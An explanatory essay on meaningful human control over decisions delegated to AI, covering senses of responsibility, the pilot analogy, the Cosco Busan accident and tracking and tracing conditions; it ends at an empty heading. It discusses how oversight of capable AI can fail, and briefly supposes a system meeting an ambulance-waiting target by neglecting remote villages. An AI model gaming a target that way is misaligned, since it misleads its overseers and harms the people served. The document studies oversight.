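# Meaningful human control over decisions delegated to AI: the pilot analogy and its limits

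## What it means to delegate a decision and stay responsible for it

Delegating a decision means giving another agent the task of deciding or acting on one's behalf while keeping the authority to limit or withdraw that task. People often delegate to someone who knows far more than they do. A patient lets the anaesthetist choose the anaesthetic, and a minister signs a flood-defence plan that she could not have drawn up and can only partly understand. Both would normally still call the purpose their own (the patient wants the operation, and the minister wants to protect the town from flooding), and if the flood defences fail, the minister will have to explain herself in parliament.

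People increasingly delegate decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which already sort loan applications, read X-rays and steer cars. Philosophers, engineers, lawyers and diplomats have asked what people need to keep for themselves when they delegate such work. Many answer "meaningful human control", which means the kind and degree of human control over an automated system that people need in order to remain responsible for what it does. They disagree about what this control requires, partly because the word "responsible" covers at least six different relations between a person and an event.

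### Six senses of responsibility

A school cook serves curry to a pupil with a peanut allergy, and the pupil falls ill. The cook caused the harm in the sense that the pupil would have been fine if the cook hadn't served the curry. But she had checked the jar of sauce, and the label listed no nuts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives a similar case, in which someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person clearly helped cause the explosion, but whether they are to blame is a separate question.

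The kitchen manager's job gave her a duty to feed the pupils safely. Adams (2014) points out in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that duties like hers are often duties to achieve something, not just to try. A ship's captain, for example, has to get the people on board safely to their destination. So the manager may have failed in her duty on a day when she did nothing wrong. The person to blame is a packer at the sauce factory, whom she has never met, who knew that the batch contained peanut and sent it out under the old label to save an hour.

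The headteacher is accountable. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens thinks that without possible consequences, the actor is only providing information. The school's governors are such a forum, and the headteacher may lose her post over the curry even though she was nowhere near the kitchen.

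Answerability is being able to give one's own reasons for a decision when asked. It is easy to confuse with accountability, because the person who has to explain a decision is usually the person who made it. Here the headteacher has to explain the choice of supplier, but the bursar made it. The bursar can say that he compared prices and hygiene records and thought the risk small. Good or bad, those reasons are his own, while the headteacher can only pass on other people's. Finally, the sauce company is legally liable, and in many legal systems it must pay damages even if its directors took every reasonable care.

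When one person stands in all six relations, as often happens, there is little need to tell them apart. The distinctions matter with an AI system because a machine can take over some of these roles far more easily than others. A program can cause harm. A legislature can pass a law making the program's owner liable without settling whether anyone is to blame. An organisation can make an official accountable by appointing her to face questions about the program, but the appointment does not give her reasons of her own for what the program did.

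### The control condition and the knowledge condition

Blame has stricter conditions than liability. Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an act if they meet two conditions. The control condition is that the person acted freely, with enough power over what they did. The knowledge condition is that they were aware of what they were doing. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) traces both conditions back through the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to Aristotle.

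A common account defines control as the power to do otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged that account in 1969 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Jones is thinking of doing something. Black wants him to do it, and will interfere with his deliberation if he shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones does it of his own accord, so Black never interferes. It seems that Jones could not have done otherwise but is still responsible, because he acted for his own reasons. Critics reply that the example either assumes determinism, which begs the question against people who think determinism rules out responsibility, or leaves Jones an alternative.

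This dispute affects what it takes to keep control of a decision delegated to a machine. If control is the power to do otherwise, a person who delegates can keep it by keeping a veto. If control depends on whether the person's own reasons produce the act, an unused veto does little to show that the person has control, and it matters more whether the delegate's conduct follows that person's reasons.

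On the knowledge condition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) works through an accident in a gym. John presses a button on the wall. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. For John to be blameworthy, it seems that he must be aware of four things:

- what he is doing (starting a treadmill with someone on it, as opposed to switching on a light);
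- that the act is wrong, or at least that it has the features that make it wrong;
- what may follow from it;
- that he could do something else instead.

Philosophers disagree about every item. On the consequences, some say John must have believed he might cause this kind of injury, while others say it is enough that he believed somebody might get hurt.

Ignorance does not always excuse, either. If John works at the gym and threw away the instruction booklet unread, most philosophers would blame him for not knowing what the button did, and therefore for what happened to Mary's arm. A stricter school holds that he is to blame for throwing the booklet away only if he understood the risk at the time. That condition would excuse a great many people, presumably including many who buy complicated software without asking how it works.

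Both conditions are harder to meet when the delegate is more capable than the person who delegates. People consult a better forecaster because it takes account of things they would miss. So they will be unaware of some consequences of following its advice, and often of the alternatives too, since the forecaster supplied the options. They also have less reason to exercise control, because overruling a more capable delegate makes things worse on average unless they can tell which cases it gets wrong. The more reliable the delegate, the fewer good reasons they have to use their veto, and they may end up with almost none.

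Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, asked several researchers about this. The philosopher Susan Schneider did not know how people could trust a system vastly smarter than themselves, because the usual methods of checking seem to fail. Joshua Greene, a psychologist, was more worried about the instructions. An employer who asks someone to sort out a problem doesn't need to tell them not to murder anybody or spend all the company's money. A machine that behaves flexibly may need all those background assumptions too, and Greene found it hard to see how people could hand over part of a task to such a machine without handing over the whole.

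Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and as of 2026 general-purpose AI systems do better than most people at advanced mathematics and much programming work. A person can still check that work by running the code or going through the proof line by line. Advice on how to spend public money is harder to test, because nobody can see how the rejected plans would have turned out.

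### In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

Engineers often describe how people and machines share work by the person's place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, a bank's program scores a loan application, and a clerk grants or refuses the loan. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, like the driver of a car that steers itself on the motorway. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time.

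A system under the last arrangement can still be under control. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of the fuel-injector pump, which works too fast for anyone to supervise. Engineers control it by building in limits on what it can do before it runs, which works because they can predict the situations it will meet. Manheim and Homewood think that nobody can design adequate limits, at least with present methods, when the setting changes or the range of possible actions is open-ended.

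They also separate control from oversight, two terms that people who write laws and standards tend to mix up. In their usage, control takes place before or during a system's operation, to prevent failures. Oversight mostly takes place afterwards, or is part of policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair them, and give people an incentive to avoid the next one. Audits of past decisions and the right to appeal to a human reviewer are both forms of oversight. Some oversight happens earlier, such as when testers attack a system before its release to find weak points, but someone with control still has to correct the faults they find to prevent a failure.

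Whether a person oversees a system or is part of its control depends partly on what one counts as the system. Take an inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of an automated production line. If the system is the machinery, the inspector oversees it from outside; if it is the whole factory process, the inspector is a human in the loop and part of its control. Manheim and Homewood leave that classification to management and care more about whether the arrangement does its job. Sometimes it doesn't, as when a person is formally in the loop but only approves whatever a computer has already worked out, in an organisation that makes no room for their judgement.

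### Where the phrase "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a British argument about weapons. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, assured the House of Lords that weapons systems would always operate under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as only a small technical step, and as entirely legal if the controlling system applied the laws of war properly.

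The British organisation Article 36, which works to prevent harm from weapons, argued in *Killer Robots* (2013) that a promise of "human control" without further detail commits a government to very little, because somebody always sets some parameters for a mission. On its account, control over an individual attack is meaningful only if its planners have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects, a human operator starts the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

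Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control". His later co-author Heather Roff recalls, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, that in private he called it a "political concept", a means of getting states to the negotiating table. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Roff and Moyes start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control. They want human control before, during and after the use of a weapon, from its design to the inquiry that follows an attack.

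Roff now thinks that talk of loops has confused the subject. She uses "human control" to mean a set of processes and rules, and she points out that nobody has ever had physical control of a weapon after releasing it, whether from a sling or a missile silo.

The phrase "meaningful human control" probably spread partly because it was vague. In *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research observed that people were dropping Article 36's words "over individual attacks". This left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. By 2018, when the International Committee of the Red Cross published *Autonomous weapons* on its blog, the phrase had broad support among states but no agreed meaning. Writers on self-driving cars and surgical robots also adopted it, and it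 is now common in discussions of AI in general.

### A health authority and its budget

Suppose a regional health authority has a fixed sum to spend next year on hospitals, ambulances, mental-health clinics and vaccination, and asks an AI system how to divide it. The board states the purpose, which is to help people across the region live longer and healthier lives without any district losing its emergency care. The system analyzes the records, forecasts the effects of several thousand possible budgets and ranks them. In recent years its forecasts have been more accurate than those of the authority's own planners. The board members have a week to decide, and they read a summary and vote for the top-ranked budget.

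Whether that budget is under meaningful human control depends on how we interpret each of those three words. The human could most obviously be the board, but the developers chose the system's training data, the planners supplied this year's figures, and the government allowed health authorities to use such systems. The patients live with the result but had no say in any of these decisions. Some of these people may also lack the training to judge a forecast, which would make them doubtful candidates for exercising control. Control could mean control over the data, over the final choice, or over whether to use a machine in budgeting at all.

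"Meaningful" is just as ambiguous. It can describe the control, in which case the worry is that the board approved the decision without real scrutiny. It can also describe the matters over which people want control. For example, many people would want to decide for themselves how to weigh a year of an old person's life against a year of a child's, however good the forecasts. "Human" can even be read as describing only the manner of control, so that a machine could exercise it alone, provided that it responded to moral considerations as people do.

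If stroke patients in one district die waiting for ambulances, the board will be accountable, since it has to explain itself to the government and the public. Its members are less obviously answerable. They can say why they wanted people to live longer, healthier lives and why they trusted the system, but they may have no explanation for why this district got fewer ambulances except the system's ranking.

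People seem to remain responsible for a decision when they rely on a human expert. There are five main positions on whether they also remain responsible when they delegate a decision to an AI system more capable than themselves, and on whether meaningful human control is a good test of when they may do so. According to the pilot analogy, people keep what matters as long as they choose the destination, even if they leave the steering to the expert. On a philosophical account of control, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its results must be traceable to someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Others emphasise authorisation, and want people either to make each grave decision themselves or to set firm limits before the system runs. Critics of delegation object that it can lead to harms for which somebody ought to be responsible but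 nobody meets the conditions of responsibility. Finally, some hold that people should let a machine decide where it decides better than they do, because keeping the decision means accepting worse results.

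## The pilot analogy: people choose the destination, the expert steers

A passenger on a flight to Lisbon can't fly the plane, but she, not the pilot, decided to go there. According to the pilot analogy, people can delegate to a more capable AI system in the same way, because choosing a goal doesn't require the skill to reach it.

If the pilot analogy is right, the health authority's board has done its part once it has stated its purpose. Its members can't reproduce the forecasts behind the budget, but on this view that is no more worrying than a passenger being unable to land a plane in a crosswind.

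### Plato's ship

Plato made the most famous early use of the comparison, to argue that experts should rule. In the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930), Socrates describes a ship whose master is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board, but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has ever learned to steer. They insist that steering can't be taught, and are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says it can. Some drug the shipmaster or get him drunk, take over the ship and feast on its stores. They praise as a great navigator whoever is best at persuading or forcing the shipmaster to hand over the helm. They dismiss the true pilot, who has studied the seasons, the winds and the stars, as a useless stargazer.

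Shorey's notes identify the shipmaster as the Athenian people, the sailors as the politicians of the day, and the true pilot as the philosopher. Plato adds that people who need governing should go to the person who knows how to govern, just as a sick man goes to the doctor's door. Steinbauer's *The Ship of Fools* relays the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's summary of the argument: ruling is a skill, like medicine or navigation, and it is rational to leave skills to experts; in a democracy the people rule, and they are not experts, so democracy is irrational.

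In a 1956 essay on Plato's political analogies, the philosopher Renford Bambrough made a well-known objection to the comparisons with navigation and medicine. As *Plato on Democracy and Expertise* reports it, he argued that they beg the question because they assume that experts can settle political questions as they settle questions in those crafts. The assumption is easy to miss in Plato's story because nobody on the ship discusses where it is going. A navigator can work out a safe course to Egypt or to Sicily, but his charts don't show which one he should visit. That depends on what the owner has to sell or whom the passengers want to see.

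Plato thought that philosophers know what is good and just, and can look to that knowledge when they make laws, as a painter looks at a model. The true pilot in Plato's ship analogy would therefore know the right port as well as the way there. Henwood (1979) reads the whole *Republic* as resting on a short argument that moral knowledge exists, that having it qualifies a person to rule, and that the people who have it are therefore entitled to rule.

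Someone who wants people to keep the choice of destination can argue that knowledge doesn't give anyone a right to decide, without denying that moral knowledge exists. Suppose a pilot knows her passengers well enough to be sure that they would enjoy Porto more than Lisbon. She can tell them so before they book, but if they choose Lisbon, she has no right to fly them to Porto. If the same is true of machines, the pilot analogy could apply even to an AI system that gave better moral advice than most people.

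### The smug pilots

A *New Yorker* cartoon by Will McPhail revived the comparison in January 2017, setting it on a plane. A man stands up in the cabin and complains that "these smug pilots have lost touch with regular passengers like us." He asks who thinks he should fly the plane, and the passengers raise their hands. Many readers took it as a joke about the voters who had just elected Donald Trump.

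*The false choice*, a post on a blog about choosing officials by lottery, objected that the cartoon leaves room only for rule by experts or a demagogue. Pilots fly to the destination on the passengers' tickets, and a pilot who goes somewhere else is a hijacker. According to the post, the real question was who should decide where everyone is going.

The analogy is a good reply to the cartoon, though some commenters on the post found problems with it. One pointed out that airlines decide which destinations to offer, much as political parties do, and passengers can choose only from those. The author conceded that a chartered plane would be a closer comparison, and that it might be better to drop the analogy altogether. Another commenter thought the whole comparison was wrong because a pilot manages a machine, while politics deals with values, legitimacy and power, and because the members of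 a society aren't passive like passengers.

The health authority's board is like someone who charters a plane, because it wrote its own statement of purpose. The patients are like passengers on a flight that someone else booked. If they chose the destination at all, they did so in elections, by voting for one of the options the parties offered.

### Citizens choose the aims, experts find the means

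The political philosopher Thomas Christiano worked out in detail how a whole society could divide the labour this way in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012). He starts from a problem that the economist Anthony Downs raised in the 1950s. A single vote hardly ever changes an election result, so a self-interested voter has little reason to study policy. Christiano thinks the problem remains even for people who care a great deal about good government, because they have jobs and families, and studying policy is a full-time job.

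His solution is that citizens are "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims. He defines these aims as everything people value for its own sake, together with the trade-offs between those values. They can include limits on the state as well as goals for it. Parties put together packages of aims, voters choose among them, legislators strike bargains, and experts and officials work out the means. For example, economists can study whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and by how much, but citizens should decide how many lost jobs would be too many to accept for better pay.

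Christiano gives several reasons for having people choose the aims and leaving the means to experts. People come to understand their values and interests through living, without the kind of study that tax law requires. Whoever sets the aims largely controls the society, provided everyone else does their part. The choice of aims also reflects people's backgrounds and interests more than the choice of a scientific theory does, so it matters more that everyone has an equal say in it. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), he adds that some people may well be better than others at thinking about aims, but in a society with many different values nobody can say uncontroversially who those people are.

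Christiano also largely accepts that non-experts may act on reasons they don't understand. A politician may base a law on one economic theory without being able to defend it against its rivals. Christiano thinks her decision can still be legitimate if the theory has substantial support among economists. Experts filter out the theories that almost none of them accept, and she may choose among the rest. Critics such as Guido Pincione and Fernando Tesón say that voters ignore what economists know, and give minimum wages and trade protection as examples. Christiano replies that economists disagree about both.

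In his 2019 article, Christiano argues against sceptics about democracy who infer from surveys that voters can't promote their own interests. In these surveys, between 30% and 60% of people get basic questions about politics wrong. Christiano points out that people do just as badly on questions about what is in their food, how their machines work and what tax law requires, yet they manage reasonably well because they can rely on doctors, mechanics and friends. He also cites cases where excluded groups got the vote. After the Voting Rights Act of 1965, for example, Black and poor white people in the American South fairly soon regained much of the schooling and other state spending they had lost when southern states disenfranchised them.

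The best support for the pilot analogy is probably that hardly anyone in a modern society would be pursuing their own ends if that required understanding the reasons behind everything others do for them.

In Christiano's version, however, people have to specify more than they do when they book a flight. Their aims must be definite enough to guide policy, and must cover the trade-offs. The health authority's "longer and healthier lives" isn't a complete instruction in the way "Lisbon" is, so someone or something will have to settle whatever the board leaves open during the analysis.

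Experts can also influence which aims people choose. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, argues that Christiano leaves out one kind of expert, the "choice architect", who knows how to steer people's choices by changing how the options are presented. People often decide differently when the same problem is worded differently. A board member might reject a plan on reading that 10% of patients will die under it, but accept it on reading that 90% will survive. Ivanković doesn't think this defeats Christiano's ideal, but it does mean that whoever writes the briefing has some influence over the destination, and in the health authority that may well be the AI system.

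### What keeps experts faithful

All of this depends on the experts pursuing the aims citizens have chosen, which Christiano calls "a very big if". He describes four mechanisms that can help.

Solidarity is one reason people can trust an expert. An economist who belongs to a political party usually wants roughly what its other members want, so they can trust her even when they can't check her work. A shared experience, such as having the same disease, can have a similar effect.

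He calls another one "overlapping understanding." The economist can explain most of her theory to a policy analyst, who knows some economics and a good deal about how laws are made. The analyst can explain the main points to a politician or a journalist, who can explain them to the public. Some content is lost at each step, occasionally including the details needed to choose between two theories. But many people along the way understand part of what the economist is doing, and some of them will notice if it stops making sense.

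Competition helps because experts in rival parties have a strong incentive to point out each other's mistakes. Experts who get things wrong, or who pursue aims other than those they were given, also face sanctions. Their colleagues may think less of them, politicians may stop consulting them, and voters may vote out the party they advise.

Christiano claims only that a political system can work like this, and he admits the evidence is incomplete. He also thinks non-experts can establish that experts' approval is a reliable guide only if all four mechanisms are present to a significant degree. So it matters what happens to these mechanisms when the expert is an AI system.

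Competition seems the easiest to keep. The authority could put the same question to systems from several developers and look into any disagreement. Agreement would be less reassuring if the developers had trained their systems on much the same data.

Overlapping understanding works as long as some human planners can follow most of the analysis. If even the best planners can't follow the system's reasoning, they can't explain it to others. The board can ask the system for a simpler explanation, but its understanding then depends on the system it wants to check.

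Sanctions and solidarity change more. A program can't lose a professional reputation as an economist can, so the sanctions have to fall on its developer, who may lose a contract. Developers try to train systems to pursue their users' aims, which is something like solidarity. But people judge one another's loyalty by things like a shared illness or twenty years in the same party, and a program has no such history.

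### Passenger, ship's master, airline pilot

People who compare AI systems to pilots may have any of three arrangements in mind, each with a different role for the human.

A passenger doesn't need to know how to fly. She exercises nearly all her control before the doors close, when she picks a destination and an airline or decides to take the train instead.

The master of a large ship keeps command while a harbour pilot directs the navigation. Ships usually take a pilot on board to enter or leave a port, because the pilot knows the local currents, channels and traffic far better than a master who may never have been there. The pilot tells the crew what course to steer and how fast to go. Under international rules on watchkeeping, the master and the officer of the watch remain responsible for the ship's safety while the pilot is on board. They should agree a plan with the pilot, follow the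 ship's progress, and step in if the pilot is taking it into danger. The usual exception is the Panama Canal, where the canal's pilot takes control of the ship's navigation and movement.

An airline pilot supervising an autopilot is the expert, and can fly the plane by hand if the autopilot reaches its limits. Even highly trained crews can find it difficult to take over, as the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 suggested. The comparison fits badly, though, when the AI system is better than its supervisor at the whole task.

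The passenger and the master are therefore the more useful models for delegating to a more capable system. People who act as passengers need a way to choose well and a reason to trust the pilot. Those who act as masters also need enough general competence to notice when the pilot is going wrong.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, asks what people would still need to be able to do if AI systems perfectly carried out every task that somebody specified. Yao stipulates that these systems have no authority to decide which purposes should govern or whose interests should count, which makes this close to a pure case of the pilot analogy. Yao answers that people must be able to set and revise goals, give reasons for relying on a result, challenge it, refuse or redesign the arrangement, and take part in the practices in which they learn to do these things.

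That is much more than buying a ticket. Setting goals, for example, includes noticing when a measurable target has replaced the purpose behind it. The health authority's system might cut average ambulance waiting times by neglecting a few remote villages, and a board that no longer asked what the target was for might see only an improvement. Yao doesn't expect everybody to have all these abilities. It is enough for them to be spread among the people affected, the professionals who deal with those people, and wider public and professional communities, so that a patient with a complaint can find somebody able to take it up.

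### The Cosco Busan

An accident in San Francisco Bay shows that a master's command can give little actual control, though the position looks attractive because it combines expert steering with human command.

On the morning of 7 November 2007, the container ship Cosco Busan left Oakland for South Korea with a local pilot directing its navigation. Heavy fog had cut visibility to less than a quarter of a mile, according to Marine Link's *Multiple Factors Caused Container Ship Accident* (2009). The ship, 131 feet wide, had to pass through a 2,200-foot gap between two towers of the Bay Bridge, according to Roth-Roffy's *Allision of Hong Kong-Registered Containership M/V Cosco Busan* ("allision" is the maritime word for hitting something that isn't moving). The ship's bridge had two radars and an electronic chart.

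At about 8:22 the pilot asked the master what the red triangles on the electronic chart meant. They marked two buoys, one on either side of a bridge tower. At about 8:30 the ship struck the base of that tower. In *Allision of Hong Kong-Registered Containership M/V Cosco Busan with the Delta Tower* (2009), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that the tower tore a 212-foot gash in the ship's side and that about 53,500 gallons of fuel oil ran into the bay. Nobody was hurt, but the oil fouled some 26 miles of shoreline, killed more than 2,500 birds, and cost more than $70 million to clean up.

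The NTSB blamed a medically unfit pilot, an ineffective master and poor communication between them. The pilot had been taking about half a dozen prescription drugs that can impair performance. In FreightWaves' *NTSB reports on COSCO Busan accident*, the agency's acting chairman, Mark Rosenker, calls it very troubling that such a man was directing a 68,000-ton ship through fog and under a busy bridge. The master had failed to oversee the pilot's performance and the ship's progress effectively. The NTSB also faulted the ship's operator for not training the crew adequately, and the Coast Guard for not providing adequate medical oversight even though the pilot had reported his conditions and medicines to it. According to Bunker Index's *Coast Guard releases Cosco Busan findings* (2009), the list of main causes from the Coast Guard's own inquiry begins with the pilot, who went too fast in near-zero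 visibility and lost track of where he was.

The master had the authority to slow the ship and the instruments to follow its course, but the ship still hit the bridge. The NTSB looked into whether his experience of the bay or cultural differences had affected his performance. Whatever the explanation, a master who doesn't question the pilot has in practice no more control than a passenger, though people will still blame him for an accident.

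The accident also gives some reason to hope that people can supervise an expert who knows more than they do, because they can sometimes tell that the expert is in trouble without being able to do the expert's job. With hindsight, the pilot's question about the red triangles was a warning. A master doesn't need to know the local currents to be surprised that a San Francisco pilot is asking him about the symbols around the Bay Bridge, and he could have slowed down until they both knew where they were.

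It is less clear that this would help with an AI system. People have a lifetime's practice at noticing when another person is confused, tired or unwell, but an AI system's prose may be just as fluent when its interpretation of the data is wrong.

### What a passenger's trust rests on

Airline passengers trust strangers with their lives and seldom watch the pilot for warning signs. They have good reasons for this trust. The destination is fixed before they board, the pilot is licensed and shares the risk of a crash, and airlines have a long record of safe flights. When accidents happen, investigators study them to prevent more, and the law holds someone liable for the harm.

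An AI system has none of these by nature, at least not completely. It comes closest to having a track record. Developers and users can run the same program on thousands of past cases, which would take a human forecaster years. The health authority also has several years of forecasts to compare with what happened. But a track record supports trust only in conditions like those it covers. Even if the forecasts were excellent in ordinary winters, that is weak evidence that they would be accurate in an epidemic.

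A process for investigating AI failures could be set up, and in some ways the work would be easier than investigating ship accidents. Investigators could run a program repeatedly on the same inputs and change one input at a time, whereas they could not put the Cosco Busan's pilot back on the bridge to see whether he would make the same mistake again. They would need complete records, access to the exact version of the system, and independence from its developer. American law bars people from using NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which separates the inquiry into what went wrong from the argument about who should pay. An agency that investigated AI failures might want similar protection.

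Governments could license AI systems too, but a licence is only as reliable as the checks behind it. The pilot of the Cosco Busan had told the Coast Guard about his medicines and was still on duty. A program can also change overnight in ways a pilot cannot, so a licence would have to apply to a particular version. And if the system is more capable than its examiners, they may be able to test its results but not its reasoning.

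Legislatures can decide who is liable when a system causes harm. A program has no money or liberty to lose, so a developer, an owner or a user will have to bear the liability, and victims may have trouble finding out which one was at fault.

An AI system doesn't share the danger as a pilot does, and it is hard to see how anyone could make it do so. A pilot has the same reason as her passengers to want a safe landing, whether or not anybody is checking on her. If the health authority's budget goes badly and ambulances are delayed, the system won't be harmed. A contract can put the developer's money at risk, but that is a weaker incentive than physical danger, and the engineers who designed the Boeing 737 MAX weren't on board when two of the planes crashed. Shared danger still can't replace competence, as the pilot of the Cosco Busan was aboard when the ship hit the tower.

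The whole analogy depends on a fixed destination. That is easy to set for a narrow task, such as finding the shortest route for an ambulance. When the purpose is broad, it is hard to tell whether it has been achieved. A passenger can tell within minutes of landing whether she is in Lisbon, but the board may wait ten years to learn whether people are living longer, and even then it won't be obvious how much the budget affected the result.

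Christiano later saw a gap in his own account. In his 2019 article he says that, besides choosing their society's aims, citizens need reasonable confidence that the society is pursuing them, partly so that they can reconsider the aims once they see the results. That confidence depends on factual knowledge, which Downs expected to be spread very unevenly, with better-off people knowing more.

If the board learns how the budget is working only from the system's own reports, it is like a passenger who can't see out of the window and has to take the pilot's word that the plane has landed in Lisbon. The board would do better to get its figures on deaths and ambulance waiting times from people who had no part in drawing up the budget, and to decide before the year begins which results would make it change its plans.

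## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

The health authority's board could state its purpose well and still get a system that pursued something slightly different, so it would need some way to detect the difference. The pilot analogy leaves this out, because it assumes that people stay in control as long as they choose the destination. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions that a system must meet for people to have the kind of control that responsibility requires. The system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant human reasons, and somebody has to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it.

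Both authors are philosophers at Delft University of Technology, and they wanted conditions that engineers could design for.

### Guidance control

The account of control as responsiveness to human reasons started from a theory about people acting without machines. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an act only if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process leading to the act, which they call a mechanism, respond to reasons and be the person's own.

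A person can be responsive to reasons without always doing the right thing. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) summarises the theory as requiring that the mechanism lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in some. Someone who knows she should apologise but can't be bothered may pass this test. A man with severe agoraphobia may fail it if he sees a stranger collapse in the street and knows he could help at little risk, but his phobia keeps him indoors however strong the reasons for going out.

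Fischer and Ravizza's theory fits Frankfurt's example of Jones and Black. Black would have stopped Jones from deciding otherwise, but Jones's own deliberation still responded to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza look at how the mechanism that actually produced the decision tends to work, and don't require that the person could have brought about a different outcome.

People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They have to see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects, and they need good evidence for both beliefs. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the mechanism isn't their own because somebody else put it there. By contrast, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly chosen a random method and is responsible for the result.

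### From a person to a system

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of what goes on inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from philosophers who think the mind extends into the tools people use, so that a notebook can serve as part of someone's memory. If a notebook can be part of how someone decides, so can a forecasting program. The mechanism behind the health budget would then include the AI system, the planners who supply its figures, the summary and the board's vote.

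This step is easier for compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes fully explain them. Some of their opponents think responsibility depends on a special human power to escape such causes. On that view, delegating a decision to a machine might immediately remove responsibility, because the machine lacks that power. A compatibilist can instead ask whether the whole system of people and machines works in the right way.

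Roff and Moyes used their "fire" button example to argue that human presence alone isn't enough for meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that even someone with real influence over the outcome may lack control, because they can't respond well under the circumstances or don't know what the system can do.

### The tracking condition

The tracking condition requires a system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices or layers of software stand between a person and the final effects.

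"Tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a woman is watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final, and goes to make coffee when Federer is about to win. Rain stops play, and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final between the same players. She comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, and turns off the television, sure that he is this year's champion. Play then resumes and he wins. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but it wasn't knowledge, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Nozick says that knowledge has to track the facts, meaning that someone who knows something would believe it if it were true and wouldn't if it were false.

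A machine can fail in the same way. One program seemed to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly, but it was tracking the wrong property. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the program detected only the snow, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track both facts and reasons. For example, a military system should detect whether there are children near a target, and its behaviour should also change if the commander's moral reasons change. They don't require perfect responsiveness, so people have to decide how much is enough for each purpose. A robot that cares for patients should respond to signs of distress more readily than one that serves customers in a shop.

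People can also make tracking easier by changing the surroundings. If a self-driving car can't deal safely with cyclists, a city could give such cars their own lanes.

The condition requires the system to track human reasons but doesn't specify whose. They could be those of a user, a designer or a legislature, and they could be bad reasons. If a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack precisely as she intended, then on this account she has meaningful human control over it and is therefore to blame.

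### The tracing condition

Philosophers already used tracing to explain why drunk drivers are responsible for their accidents. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to reasons at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his first drinks that evening, when he knew he would be driving home.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to cases with many people and machines. Their tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets two requirements:

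- they understand, or are in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the possible effects of using it;
- they understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of how the system affects the world and because of their own role.

The condition requires the same person to understand the system's weaknesses and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but lack the training to see the weaknesses. The condition fails because nobody in either group meets both requirements.

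Tracing also matters before anything goes wrong, because a person who understands the system and feels responsible for it can act to prevent harm. Van den Hoven had earlier argued that operators have a duty to check, before they start work, whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. An airline pilot, for example, should find out when he can overrule the collision-avoidance system. He can't inspect everything himself, so he relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them failed in their duty, responsibility for an accident may trace back to that person. Designers also have a duty to make the pilot's checks possible.

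Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a person can control something through technology and from far away, provided that it responds to the right reasons and somebody understands it and takes responsibility for it. They partly agree with Roorda, who had argued that commanders can control an autonomous weapon by following NATO's procedures for choosing targets, even if no person takes part in the attack itself. But they doubt that following the procedure is enough, because a general may have an official duty to judge things that she isn't able to judge. These include how accurate the weapon is, whether civilians may be nearby, whether the enemy could tamper with the weapon's software and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

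### Distant and immediate reasons

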